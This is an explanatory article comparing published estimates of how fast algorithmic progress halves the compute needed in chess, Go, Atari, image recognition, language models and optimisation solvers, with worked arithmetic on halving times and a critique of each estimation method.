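# How fast algorithms have cut the compute needed in games, vision and language models: the published estimates compared

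## What a halving time measures and how it is estimated

In artificial intelligence, algorithmic progress means getting the same result from less computation. A program from 2020 may play chess, label photographs or predict text as well as one from 2015 with a fraction of the arithmetic, because people found better ways to build and train it. Researchers usually express the speed of this progress as a halving time, which is how long it takes for the resources needed for a fixed level of performance to fall by half. Many papers instead write "doubling time of efficiency", which is the same number because a system that needs half the compute for a task is twice as efficient.

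Published halving times range from 25 days to more than a year and a half. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives 25 days for the video game Dota 2, 4 months for the board game Go and 16 months for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives about 9 months for ImageNet. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives about 8 months for language models. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) gives 10 to 18 months for Atari video games, counted in game frames. A chess test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* implies more than a year and a half.

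Halving times vary widely among games. Those for Dota 2 (25 days) and Go (4 months) are much shorter than ImageNet's 16 months, but chess and Atari are at the slow end of the list, so the figures don't show that games in general improve fastest. The figures also differ in the resource counted, the years covered and the method of estimation, and any of these can change a halving time by more than the gap between Go and ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown caution that their Go and Dota 2 figures belong to a different regime, because the figures cover short periods and come mostly from one research group.

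### The arithmetic

Suppose a result that once took some amount of a resource takes R times less after an elapsed time t. Then

halving time = t × ln 2 / ln R

The ratio ln R / ln 2 is the number of halvings in R, and the formula divides the elapsed time by that number. If a system needs 8 times less compute after 12 months, the requirement has halved three times (8 = 2 × 2 × 2), so the halving time is 4 months.

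The annual factor, how many times less of the resource is needed after one year, is 2 raised to the power 12/h, where h is the halving time in months. Going the other way, an improvement of 3× per year is a halving time of 7.6 months. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, prefers doublings per year, which is log₂ R divided by the number of years; a halving time of 16 months is 0.75 doublings per year. Modest differences in halving time compound quickly:

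| Halving time | Annual factor | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | about 33,000 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | about 180 |
| 9 months | 2.5 | about 100 |
| 12 months | 2 | 32 |
| 16 months | 1.7 | about 13 |
| 24 months | 1.4 | about 6 |

The formula gives a rate for any two points, even if the decline between them was unsteady or the interval was short. A halving time of 25 days would imply an annual factor of about 25,000, which is a good reason not to extrapolate it over a year. The dates also matter a lot over short intervals. If the 8× saving above took 15 months rather than 12, because the older system was finished three months before it was announced, the halving time is 5 months instead of 4.

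Averaging halving times also gives the wrong average rate of progress, because a halving time is the inverse of a rate. If one field has a halving time of 6 months and another has one of 24 months, the plain average is 15 months. But the fields go through 2 and 0.5 halvings a year, which averages to 1.25 a year, or one every 9.6 months.

### Which resource falls by half

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a system. Developers often leave it out of their papers, so outsiders estimate it. Erdil and Besiroglu describe two methods. One is to count the operations in a single forward pass through the network, triple that to include the backward pass that adjusts the network's weights, and multiply by the number of training examples and the number of passes through them. The other is to multiply training time by the number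 of processors, their peak speed, and a utilization rate, which they often assume is 0.3. With that rate, ten days on one processor with a peak of 10¹⁴ operations per second is about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the processor actually ran at 45% of its peak, the true figure would be 50% higher.

Search compute is the compute a game program uses to choose moves during play. It is the natural measure for a classical chess engine, whose strength comes largely from how many positions it can examine before moving. Game frames measure experience rather than arithmetic. Dorner defines sample efficiency as one divided by the number of frames a learning system needs to reach a given score, which matters wherever experience is slow or expensive to collect, as with a physical robot. Some papers report raw processor hours, which fall when processors get faster even if the algorithm stays the same. Some report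 costs in dollars, which, as Hernandez and Brown point out, combine the effects of better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud services and fuller use of each chip's capacity.

Saving one of these does not necessarily save another. An Atari player that learned from half as many frames but did four times as many updates per frame would double its training compute. Dorner notes that several techniques for improving sample efficiency, such as updating the network more often, need extra compute. Similarly, giving a Go program a larger network that learns faster could reduce the compute needed to train it but increase the compute needed to run it. Lu gives the same warning about rates for training efficiency and rates for the cost of running a model, even when both are converted to doublings per year.

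Most of these counts also cover only the final training run. They leave out failed attempts, the search for good settings and earlier versions, a limitation acknowledged by Dorner and by Hernandez and Brown.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data. A laboratory with 100 times the physical compute of its predecessor, and methods that need a tenth as much, has 1,000 times the effective compute. Hernandez and Brown describe it as how far one would have had to scale up the old methods, with more compute, parameters and data but no better techniques, to match the new ones. If a paper reports that effective compute doubles every 9 months "from algorithms", the halving time is 9 months.

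### What stays fixed

Estimating a halving time requires holding performance constant. Researchers could instead hold compute constant and measure how much the score rises, but scores are hard to interpret. Dorner observes that doubling the score in a game need not mean playing twice as well in any useful sense, whereas needing twice as many frames to reach the same score means half the sample efficiency.

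Strength in chess and Go is usually measured in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result of their games. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%. The gap between two versions of one engine tends to be wider when they play each other than when they are rated on a list with many different engines.

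The common measure for Atari is the median human-normalized score. Researchers rescale each game's score so that random play is 0% and a human tester's score is 100%, then take the median across games. A system can have a high median while failing badly at the hardest games.

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word (or word fragment) as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options.

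The performance level chosen as the target can change the estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that an easy target makes algorithms look less important, because early systems could have reached it with moderately more compute. Early systems might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, so the measured saving is larger.

### Five methods of estimation

The rating residual is the oldest approach to game programs. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes it as subtracting the approximate contribution of hardware from overall progress. Suppose the best program gains 500 Elo points in ten years, while its hardware doubles in speed five times and each doubling adds 60 points. Hardware then accounts for 300 points. The other 200 equal the gain from 3.3 more doublings, which over ten years gives a halving time of 36 months.

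The result depends heavily on the figure of 60 points per doubling. With the same history, 40 points per doubling gives a halving time of 16 months, and 80 points gives 96. Grace found estimates for chess that differ at least this much, and the gain per doubling also tends to shrink as programs get stronger. Economists have a similar problem with the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that measured labour and capital leave unexplained, because any error in what they subtract ends up in the residual. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws this parallel for AI.

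A pairwise comparison needs only two systems, an older one and a newer one that reaches the same performance with less compute. Say a program took 1,000 units of compute to train, and a program released 12 months later matched it after 125 units. The compute needed fell by a factor of eight, which is three halvings in 12 months, so the halving time is 4 months.

Two data points are not enough to tell a trend from a lucky jump, and people tend to make the comparison when a jump has happened. The older system may also have wasted compute for reasons unrelated to its algorithm. If it had nearly reached its final strength at 500 units and its makers kept running it anyway, the fairer ratio is 4× and the halving time is 6 months.

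A frontier line uses more of the record. It is a trend line fitted to the smallest amount of compute known, at each date, to reach the fixed performance. Suppose reaching a certain accuracy takes at least 100 units of compute with the methods known in 2014, 45 in 2015, 30 in 2016 and 12 in 2017. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of those amounts gives a halving time of about 12 months.

The typical problem is that the frontier rests on very few systems, so one erroneous or unusually good result can hold the record for years and skew the whole trend line. Fitting only the records can also produce a short halving time in a field that has mostly stagnated. Dorner therefore treats every new publication as a measurement of the state of the art, whether or not it sets a record, so that periods of stagnation count. The research organisation Epoch AI calls fitting such trend lines the "lines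 on a graph" approach and likewise regards the small number of data points as its main weakness.

A fitted scaling model drops the requirement that systems reach exactly the same performance. The analyst collects many systems and fits an equation that explains performance by compute, data and date. In its simplest form, ignoring data, the equation is

performance = constant + a × ln(compute) + b × year

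One more year of algorithmic progress then improves performance as much as multiplying compute by e^(b/a), so the halving time is ln 2 × a/b years. For example, if a fit gives a = 0.10 and b = 0.07, a year of better algorithms improves performance about as much as doubling compute, and the halving time is about 12 months.

Ho and colleagues start from a scaling law, an equation for how a language model's prediction error falls as the number of parameters and the amount of training data grow. They model algorithmic progress as making each input more effective over time. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, the two rates add: 1/T = 1/T_N + 1/T_D, where T_N and T_D are the halving times for parameters and data. If the parameters needed halve every 24 months and the data every 12, the compute halves every 8 months.

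The assumed equation can be wrong. Newer systems are usually also bigger, so the data alone do little to separate the effect of date from the effect of compute, and the estimate depends heavily on the equation. In the invented fit above, lowering b from 0.07 to 0.05 lengthens the halving time from 12 to 17 months. Epoch AI also points out that making efficiency depend on the date alone assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which is false and could bias the estimate in either direction.

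In controlled retraining, researchers train old and new methods under the same conditions and measure the difference in compute directly, instead of relying on the historical record. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for language models. Suppose a 2015 method needs 16 times as much compute as a 2023 method to reach the same perplexity when both are trained on the same text. That is four halvings in eight years, or one every 24 months.

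How fair the comparison is depends on the tuning of training settings, such as the size of the step taken at each update. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings for an old method might shrink the gap they measured. Retraining can also give an old method advantages it didn't originally have. Hernandez and Brown note that their modern copy of an old network probably started from better initial weights than the original, which makes progress look slower. Few teams can afford to retrain anything near the size of the largest systems, so most experiment at small scale and extrapolate.

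These methods can overlap. Hernandez and Brown, for instance, retrained published image networks themselves and then drew a frontier line through the results.

### When the saving depends on scale

Some algorithmic changes are scale-dependent improvements, meaning that the proportion of compute they save grows or shrinks with the amount of compute used. Extrapolating their savings from small experiments can therefore give wrong estimates at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues account for this by replacing the single multiplier with a function f(C). If the old method needs C units of compute to reach a given level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C).

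An algorithmic improvement can save the same factor of compute at every size or save more at larger sizes. Suppose the old method scores 10 points on an invented capability index for every tenfold increase in compute, so that a million units (10⁶) gives 60 points and a trillion (10¹²) gives 120. An improvement that adds 5 points at every size shifts the line of score against log compute upward without changing its slope, so it cuts the compute needed for any score by the same factor, about 3.2. With an improvement that raises the slope from 10 points to 12, the new method reaches 60 points with 10⁵ units, a saving of 10×, and 120 points with 10¹⁰ units, a saving of 100×. If that change took two years to arrive, its halving time is 7.2 months at the smaller size and 3.6 months at the larger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also distinguishes shifting the line from changing its slope,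 and its main estimate assumes that all progress shifts the line.

A change of slope also makes it harder to separate algorithmic progress from the effect of spending more. A developer who adopts the steeper method once and then only buys more compute will measure a larger saving over the old method each year, without inventing anything more. The saving is zero when measured against the method already in use, so a calculation like that of Gundlach and colleagues can yield rapid progress or none, depending on the reference method.

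The halving time can also depend on how much search compute the engines use. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed two matches between an old and a new chess engine. The first runs the old engine on the hardware of its own day and measures how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. The second runs the new engine on modern hardware and measures how much compute the old engine needs to win. In Christiano's illustrative example, the new engine needs 1% of the old machine's compute in the first match, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the modern machine's compute in the second. The saving over the same period would be 100× by the first match and 10,000× by the second, so the second halving time would be half the first.

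## The 2013 survey of six domains: chess and Go judged by their ratings

In 2013, Grace surveyed algorithmic progress in six domains: Boolean satisfiability, game programs, physics simulation, factoring large numbers, operations research and machine learning. For games, the survey used the ratings of chess and Go programs. Such ratings existed decades before anyone counted the operations used to train a neural network.

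The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published the report. According to MIRI's announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, the report was meant to help people understand an intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems take over improving AI. Grace reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long.

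The data came from rating lists, competition results, books, lecture slides and correspondence with researchers. Grace called the survey "a collection of first glances" and suggested that running historical programs on modern hardware would give more reliable figures. Overall, she found that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats this finding "with low confidence" and adds that the data stop in 2013.

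That ratio implies a rough halving time. If algorithms contribute as much as hardware, the compute needed for a fixed result halves in the time hardware takes to double in speed, and if they contribute half as much, it takes twice as long. With hardware doubling every 18 to 24 months, the halving time is 18 to 48 months. The report gives no halving time for chess or Go, but its ratings are enough to derive one.

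### Chess

Grace estimated from several records that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. In a 1994 magazine article, L. Stephen Coles put the gain at about 40 points a year since 1960. The year-end leaders on the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rose by a fairly smooth 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. The estimates of hardware's share of the gain were very noisy but consistent with about half, which leaves about 25 points a year for algorithms.

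Converting rating gains to a halving time requires an estimate of the gain per hardware doubling, and the estimates conflict. In a 1991 book, David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that searching one level deeper in the tree of moves requires a sixfold increase in speed. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of the chess machine Belle against each other and found that each extra level added about 200 rating points, for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000. A sixfold speedup is 2.6 doublings, so the gain in that range was about 77 points per doubling. Above 2,000, roughly the level of the best programs in 1980, each extra level added less.

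Levy and Newborn defended the 200-point figure with the historical record. Between 1978 and 1989, the best programs' ratings rose 200 points with each extra level of search that faster hardware made possible. Grace found this implausible because it would leave roughly none of the improvement in those eleven years to better software.

A change of test machines at the SSDF in 2008 suggests a much lower figure. The association doubled processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores and moved from 32-bit to 64-bit software, and the average program gained 120 points. Judging by another list, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), the 64-bit software accounted for about 30 of those points and each doubling of processors for 30 to 60. Grace concluded that doubling the speed added 0 to 30 points. If doubling speed and doubling cores help equally, the 90 points not due to software come to 30 for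 each of the three doublings. Chess forums had a rule of thumb of 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the processors. Grace considered this close to the SSDF result, although 60 is at least twice the SSDF estimate for speed.

Later work gives figures close to the upper estimates. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, fitted a line through the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 per doubling. They also report that the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, planned on 200 points per tenfold increase, or 60 per doubling. The fitted figure is probably too high for hardware alone. Newer programs had both faster machines and better algorithms, and because the fit doesn't account for date, its slope includes some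 of the gain from better algorithms.

If each hardware doubling adds 60 rating points, algorithms that add 25 points a year halve the compute needed for a given rating every 29 months. The halving time is 37 months if a sixfold speedup adds 200 points, and 14 months if a doubling adds 30.

These figures hold the algorithms' share at one half while the value of a doubling varies. That isn't quite right, because the share is found by subtracting the hardware's contribution, which depends on the value of a doubling. If hardware doubles every 24 months and each doubling is worth 60 points, hardware supplies 30 of the 50 points gained each year, algorithms supply the other 20, and the halving time is 36 months. The table shows both calculations.

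| Elo points per hardware doubling | Halving time if algorithms supply half | If hardware doubles every 24 months | If hardware doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| 60 | 29 months | 36 months | 72 months |
| 77 | 37 months | 82 months | no algorithmic progress |

In the last cell, hardware alone would have added slightly more than 50 points a year, which leaves no gain to attribute to algorithms. A halving time of two and a half to three years is a fair reading of the survey's summary, but the underlying data would also fit a halving time of one year or seven years.

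Comparing engines on equal hardware avoids the subtraction, and Grace had one such comparison, from the CCRL. Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was rated 2,892, and the later Rybka 4.1 was rated 3,102 on equivalent hardware. (The report prints the gap as 204 points, but the two ratings differ by 210.) The highest-rated engine using the same number of processors, Komodo CCT, was rated 256 points above Rybka 1.1.

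At 60 points per doubling, the 210 points between the Rybka versions are worth 3.5 doublings. The report gives no date for Rybka 4.1, but the halving time is 17 months if five years separate the versions and 24 months if seven do. Komodo's 256-point lead, counted from 2006 to 2013, gives 20 months. All of these are shorter than the 29 months that the long-run record gives at the same 60 points. They still depend on the number of points assumed per doubling. Komodo's lead gives 10 months at 30 points per doubling and 25 months at 77.

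The halving time depends just as much on the choice of years here. Virtually all the progress since 2006 seems to have come in one jump in 2008, when Rybka 3 appeared. If all 210 points were gained in the three years from 2006 to 2008, the halving time for those years is about 10 months, and there was almost no progress afterwards. Grace therefore warned against generalising from recent rates to the longer record, which looked steadier. The lack of progress after 2008 is also evidence against a popular claim that strong open-source engines had sped up progress sharply by letting programmers share ideas. The programmer of Houdini, the top engine in 2013, credited open-source projects with much of its strength, but the ratings showed no recent general acceleration.

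A jump in ratings can also combine gains from hardware and software. On the SSDF list, all the progress between 2007 and 2012 came in a single jump around the end of 2008. The association had just replaced its 1,200 MHz test machines with 2.4 GHz ones, and at the same time Deep Rybka 3 overtook Rybka 2.3.1 at the top of the list. Two other lists, the CCRL and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), also jumped around then, without any change of hardware. The SSDF's jump was about 120 points larger than theirs, which is also how much the average SSDF program gained from the new machines. Grace concluded that the new hardware and the new engine had each produced a large jump.

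Some changes in the ratings don't reflect changes in playing strength. At the start of 2012, all the top engines on the CEGT list fell by about 200 points. The 2011 programs were still available and played as well as before, so the list's keepers had presumably changed their method.

### Go

Go players use stones to measure differences in strength. A stone is a free move given to the weaker player at the start to make the game even, and one amateur rank equals about one stone. Grace estimated that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades.

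The evidence for Go is patchier than for chess. Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, an annual computer tournament, played strong teenagers for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. The handicap at which programs could win fell by a little less than one stone a year on average, but it dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in another three. On KGS, an online Go server, the program Zen19 climbed nearly one rank a year from 2009. Other estimates were educated guesses by people in the field. David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, warned that the data from before programs played on KGS are poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments.

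Hardware also varied. Programmers could connect any machine to KGS and tended to bring more powerful ones to important competitions. For the years just after the survey, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists an event in November 2014 with two-core laptops and a match in October 2015 in which the program AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

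But Go researchers had measured the effect of extra compute directly. The leading programs of the time chose moves by simulating many games, called playouts, from the current position. The number of playouts is a good proxy for search compute. In a 2011 paper, Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly raised the number of playouts for their program Pachi and recorded its rating against another program. A 2008 experiment did the same on the small 9×9 board with a strong program, MoGo, and a weak one, FatMan. In both studies, each doubling added fewer points than the one before. Grace put the gain at around 100 Elo points per doubling in the middle of the range, where a program wins roughly 65% of its games against a copy of itself with half the compute.

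Estimating a halving time for Go also requires an assumption about how many Elo points a stone is worth, and rating systems differ on this. The European Go Federation puts 100 points between neighbouring amateur ranks, but these aren't ordinary Elo points. In its system a 1 kyu player beats a 2 kyu in 71% of games, which is a gap of about 160 points on the usual scale. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) equates one amateur dan rank on KGS with roughly 230 points, a 79% chance of winning. The American Go Association's system implies about 270 points according to the *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, whose author considers that clearly too much for weak players.

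If a stone and a doubling of compute are each worth 100 points, and algorithms supplied half of the stone gained each year, then algorithms added 50 points a year and halved the compute needed every 24 months. The table's second column keeps this equal split. The third instead assumes that hardware doubled every 24 months, so hardware supplied 50 points a year and algorithms supplied the rest.

| Elo points per stone | Halving time if algorithms supply half | If hardware doubles every 24 months |
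|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 160 | 15 months | 11 months |
| 230 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 270 | 9 months | 5 months |

The equal split fits ordinary hardware growth only if a stone is worth about 100 points. At 230 points, hardware could account for half of the improvement only if it doubled every 10 months. That might have happened where a team moved its program from one computer to a cluster, but otherwise algorithms must have contributed more than half. Diminishing returns from hardware also raise the share that algorithms must have contributed. If a doubling is worth 50 points rather than 100, every figure in the second column falls by half.

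A stone also tends to be worth more Elo among strong players, who turn a small advantage into a win more reliably. A steady gain of one stone a year would therefore mean faster Elo progress in the later years than in the 1980s, because programs were by then reaching dan level. For the whole period before 2013, a halving time of one to two years seems reasonable for Go, somewhat shorter than for chess. The 4-month figure for AlphaGo Zero and its successor doesn't continue this trend, because it concerns training compute and a much later kind of program.

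Thompson and colleagues offer weak evidence that algorithms played a larger role in Go than in chess. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength among chess programs but only 49% among Go programs. However, they had little information on the hardware of early Go programs, and errors in the compute figures would also lower the Go percentage.

Hernandez and Brown say that most of the survey's estimates "require substantial amounts of judgment", and they give chess and Go as examples. Both tables support this, since changing one assumed number changes the halving time by a factor of two or more.

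### Solvers for optimisation and logic problems

The survey's clearest rate comes from mixed integer programming (MIP), which means finding the best values for a set of quantities under linear constraints when some of the quantities must be whole numbers. Many planning and scheduling problems take this form. Companies sell solvers in numbered versions, so analysts can time old and new versions on the same problems and machine, without using ratings or subtracting hardware gains. Grace took the main data from a lecture by Robert Bixby, which covered versions of the solver CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 real-world problems. Speed roughly doubled each year, so the compute needed halved about every 12 months.

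Hernandez and Brown extended the series to 21 years by adding a later solver, Gurobi, and found a halving time of 13 months. They caution that Bixby headed the company that makes Gurobi and had an incentive to show fast progress. They also caution that they know of no related field with faster measured progress in the period. The test stopped every run after 30,000 seconds, which understates how slow the old solvers were and makes the estimate conservative.

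Other tests of the same software found much slower improvement. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison of CPLEX 1.2 with CPLEX 11.0, the first and last versions in the range that Grace used. The average speedup over those 16 years (a geometric mean, which keeps a few huge speedups from dominating) was 68×, a halving time of 32 months. Koch and colleagues' own comparison of solvers from around 2001 with those of 2020 found a speedup of about 50×, a halving time of roughly 40 months.

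The measured speedup depends heavily on how one treats problems that the old solver never finishes. In the test of CPLEX 1.2 against 11.0, the old version solved 15% of the problems within the time limit and the new one 67%. Koch and colleagues found 149 problems in a standard benchmark set that no old solver could solve within 24 hours. They stress that an average speedup considerably understates progress on such problems, and that an analyst can produce almost any speedup by including more of them and allowing more time.

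Boolean satisfiability (SAT) was among the slowest domains in the survey to improve. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Solvers compete on such problems every year or two, and Grace compared the best times from 2007, 2009 and 2011. According to the report's summary, the gain was 5 to 15% a year, which is a halving time of 5 to 14 years.

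The survey's detailed tables show faster progress than its summary. On 189 industrial and handcrafted problems, solving time fell by an average of 19% a year, which halves it every 3.3 years. For randomly generated problems, it fell by 12% a year at the easier end of each batch and 29% at the harder end. For the industrial and handcrafted problems, the yearly fall was 13% between 2007 and 2009, on identical hardware, and 36% between 2009 and 2011, when the organisers moved to newer processors with more memory. Grace doubted that the hardware explained the whole difference. Solving time also fell faster for harder problems, by 24% a year for those that initially took over 100 seconds and 9% for those that took under a second.

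A test covering a longer period suggests that the summary's range is too low for SAT as a whole. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999, and three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019. The new solvers on the old computer solved between 77 and 106 of 200 problems, and the old solvers on the new computer solved between 71 and 93. Better algorithms therefore helped at least as much as better hardware over about two decades, which puts SAT at the upper end of Grace's overall range.

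### How selection affects the rates

SAT also shows how much the choice of problems can matter. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, collected historical solving times to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, on unspecified hardware. That is a 16,000-fold speedup and a halving time of less than two months.

Grace warned that people notice and report the problems on which progress was fast, and that authors may have reasons to make progress look good. Easily measured abilities may also improve faster than the vaguer ones people care about, especially when developers target the measure. Grace advised treating many of the estimates as optimistic rather than representative, and trusting competitions and problems that researchers singled out early over examples chosen afterward. By that standard, chess and Go are better evidence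 than mixed integer programming, which drew attention because of its speedups. The physics simulations, where hardware and algorithms seemed to contribute about equally, are weaker evidence still, because the examples came from a report that argued for funding large simulations.

Ho and colleagues cite a broader survey of algorithms that supports the warning. In that survey, only 30 to 43% of algorithms had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size (about a million items).

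For factoring, the survey could not separate the two contributions at all. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the processor time used to set the records also grew about ten-thousand-fold after 1990.

The survey also found no compute-based rate for vision or language. Its machine-learning data consisted of scores, such as error rates in speech transcription and precision in recognising objects. The data did not include how much compute each system had used, so they cannot be used to calculate a halving time. Accuracy in parsing sentences rose from 60–77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992 and 93% in 2008. Grace described such gains as steeply diminishing in percentage terms, but noted that an extra point of accuracy may be worth more at 90% than at 30%.

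## Chess: old and new engines on the same hardware

Grace suggested running historical programs on modern hardware, which avoids much of the guesswork in the rating lists. In such a replay experiment, an old chess engine and a new one play on the same machine, and the experimenter increases the old engine's thinking time until it plays as well as the new one. The ratio of their thinking times is the saving in search compute, so the experimenter doesn't have to assume how many Elo points a doubling of hardware adds.

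### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

The main replay result comes from *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, which Hippke posted on the forum LessWrong in 2021. Hippke first tried engines from the 1990s. Pre-2001 versions of Fritz, the leading commercial engine, could not connect to modern test software. Rebel 6, another strong old engine, connected through an adaptor but lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, and a score of zero doesn't show how large the gap in strength is. From the ratings, Hippke expected one draw in about 2,200 games, so collecting ten draws would have taken about 15 days.

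Hippke settled for a shorter interval and compared two versions of Stockfish, a free open-source engine that has been at or near the top of the ratings for over a decade. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. The compute needed therefore halved five times in about eight years, or once every 19 months, and the uncertainty changes this by only half a month either way. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke assumed, but did not test, that longer games would give a similar result.

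The rating gap between the two versions is much less certain than the ratio of compute. It was 631 Elo points in the Stockfish team's own tests, which match new versions against old ones, but only 379 on the CCRL, which rates many different engines. The gap is probably larger in the team's tests because two versions of one engine evaluate most positions in nearly the same way, so a small improvement decides many games in the newer version's favor. Engines of other designs have different weaknesses, which makes the results less one-sided. Stockfish's developers also choose changes by testing them against earlier versions, and some of those changes may help less against other opponents.

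Dividing the gap by five doublings gives 126 points per doubling in self-play and 76 on the CCRL. The gap and the points per doubling have to come from the same kind of test. Dividing the self-play gap by the chess forums' figure of about 70 points per doubling, for example, would give nine halvings and a halving time of 11 months, which is much too short.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a study of how research effort turns into progress, depends on this conversion. It uses Stockfish's published ratings and a constant recommended by a major contributor to the engine, which works out at 99 points per doubling. On this basis, efficiency grew by 55% a year, so the compute needed halved every 19 months. This matches the replay, but with 70 points per doubling the same ratings would give a halving time of 13 months.

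Hippke also estimated hardware's share of the progress. A good consumer processor examined about 10 million positions per second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, roughly an eightfold increase. Eight times the compute improved Stockfish 3 by 189 points, which is 50% of the CCRL gap or 30% of the self-play gap. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of progress in computer chess and algorithms the other 50 to 70%.

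That calculation probably overstates hardware's share. Both gaps compare engines on equal or equivalent hardware, so they already include only software gains. The total gain from Stockfish 3 on a 2013 machine to Stockfish 13 on a 2021 machine would be the software gap plus roughly 189 points. Hardware's share is then 33% with the CCRL gap and 23% with the self-play gap. Counting doublings gives a similar share, 38%, because hardware supplied three and software five.

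### Why a share of progress is not a halving time

Thompson and colleagues give computing power a much larger role. In their regression, it explains 88% of the variation in chess strength, which leaves 12% for everything else, including algorithms that improved independently of computing power.

Taken literally, the regression implies almost no algorithmic progress. Programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year while their computing power grew by 38% a year. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, that growth accounts for about 34 of the 37.6 points. If better algorithms accounted for the remaining 4 points, they would have halved the compute needed only once in about 20 years, whereas in the replay the compute needed halved five times in eight years.

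The two results conflict because the regression doesn't separate computing power from the algorithms that improved alongside it. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they credit half or more of the improvement to "computing power (and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it)". They also measure computing power in chess by positions examined per second, which rises with faster code as well as faster processors.

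Even a correct estimate of algorithms' share of progress would not be enough to calculate a halving time, which also depends on how fast hardware improved. Algorithms that halve the compute needed every 24 months account for half of the progress if hardware speed doubles every 24 months, but only a third if it doubles every 12.

### Are new engines better at every speed?

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano distinguished three sources of progress, which are better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Developers write and tune engines for the machines of their day, so a modern engine could be far ahead on a modern processor but only slightly ahead on an old one. To measure this effect, Christiano proposed two matches, one at the old machine's speed and one at the new machine's. Equal compute savings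 in both would mean that the new engine is better at every speed.

Christiano offered at least $1,000 for any plausible version of the experiment and $10,000 for a clean and convincing one. In the discussion that followed, Hippke proposed rating a 1997 engine and a 2021 engine, each on both a 1997 PC and a 2021 PC. In a made-up example, the old engine scores 2,500 on the old PC and 2,900 on the new one, while the new engine scores 2,900 and 3,500. Better software adds 400 points on the old PC and 600 on the new one, and the extra 200 would suggest that the new engine is adapted to faster hardware. Because the compute needed to gain a rating point changes with speed, Christiano also wanted each engine's rating measured across a range of search budgets.

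Christiano wanted the old machine's memory limits to apply in such a test, because modern engines store many more positions as they search. He also preferred to leave out opening books and endgame tables, some of which took large computers to produce. One participant recommended Stockfish 11 as the modern engine because later versions use a neural network, which the participant thought needed more memory than a 1997 PC had.

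Hippke's posts covered parts of this test but did not give the four ratings for 1997 and 2021. The replay of Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13 gave the older engine extra compute. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020), an earlier post, limited how many positions the newer Stockfish 8 could search, to match the speed of old processors. Stockfish 8 reached Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at roughly the speed of a 100 MHz 486 PC from 1994. Hippke estimated its advantage over older programs at no more than a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute, and found a smaller gap on the still slower 386 PCs. The smaller gap fits Christiano's idea of adaptation, but it may instead arise because very slow machines leave little room for any algorithm to help.

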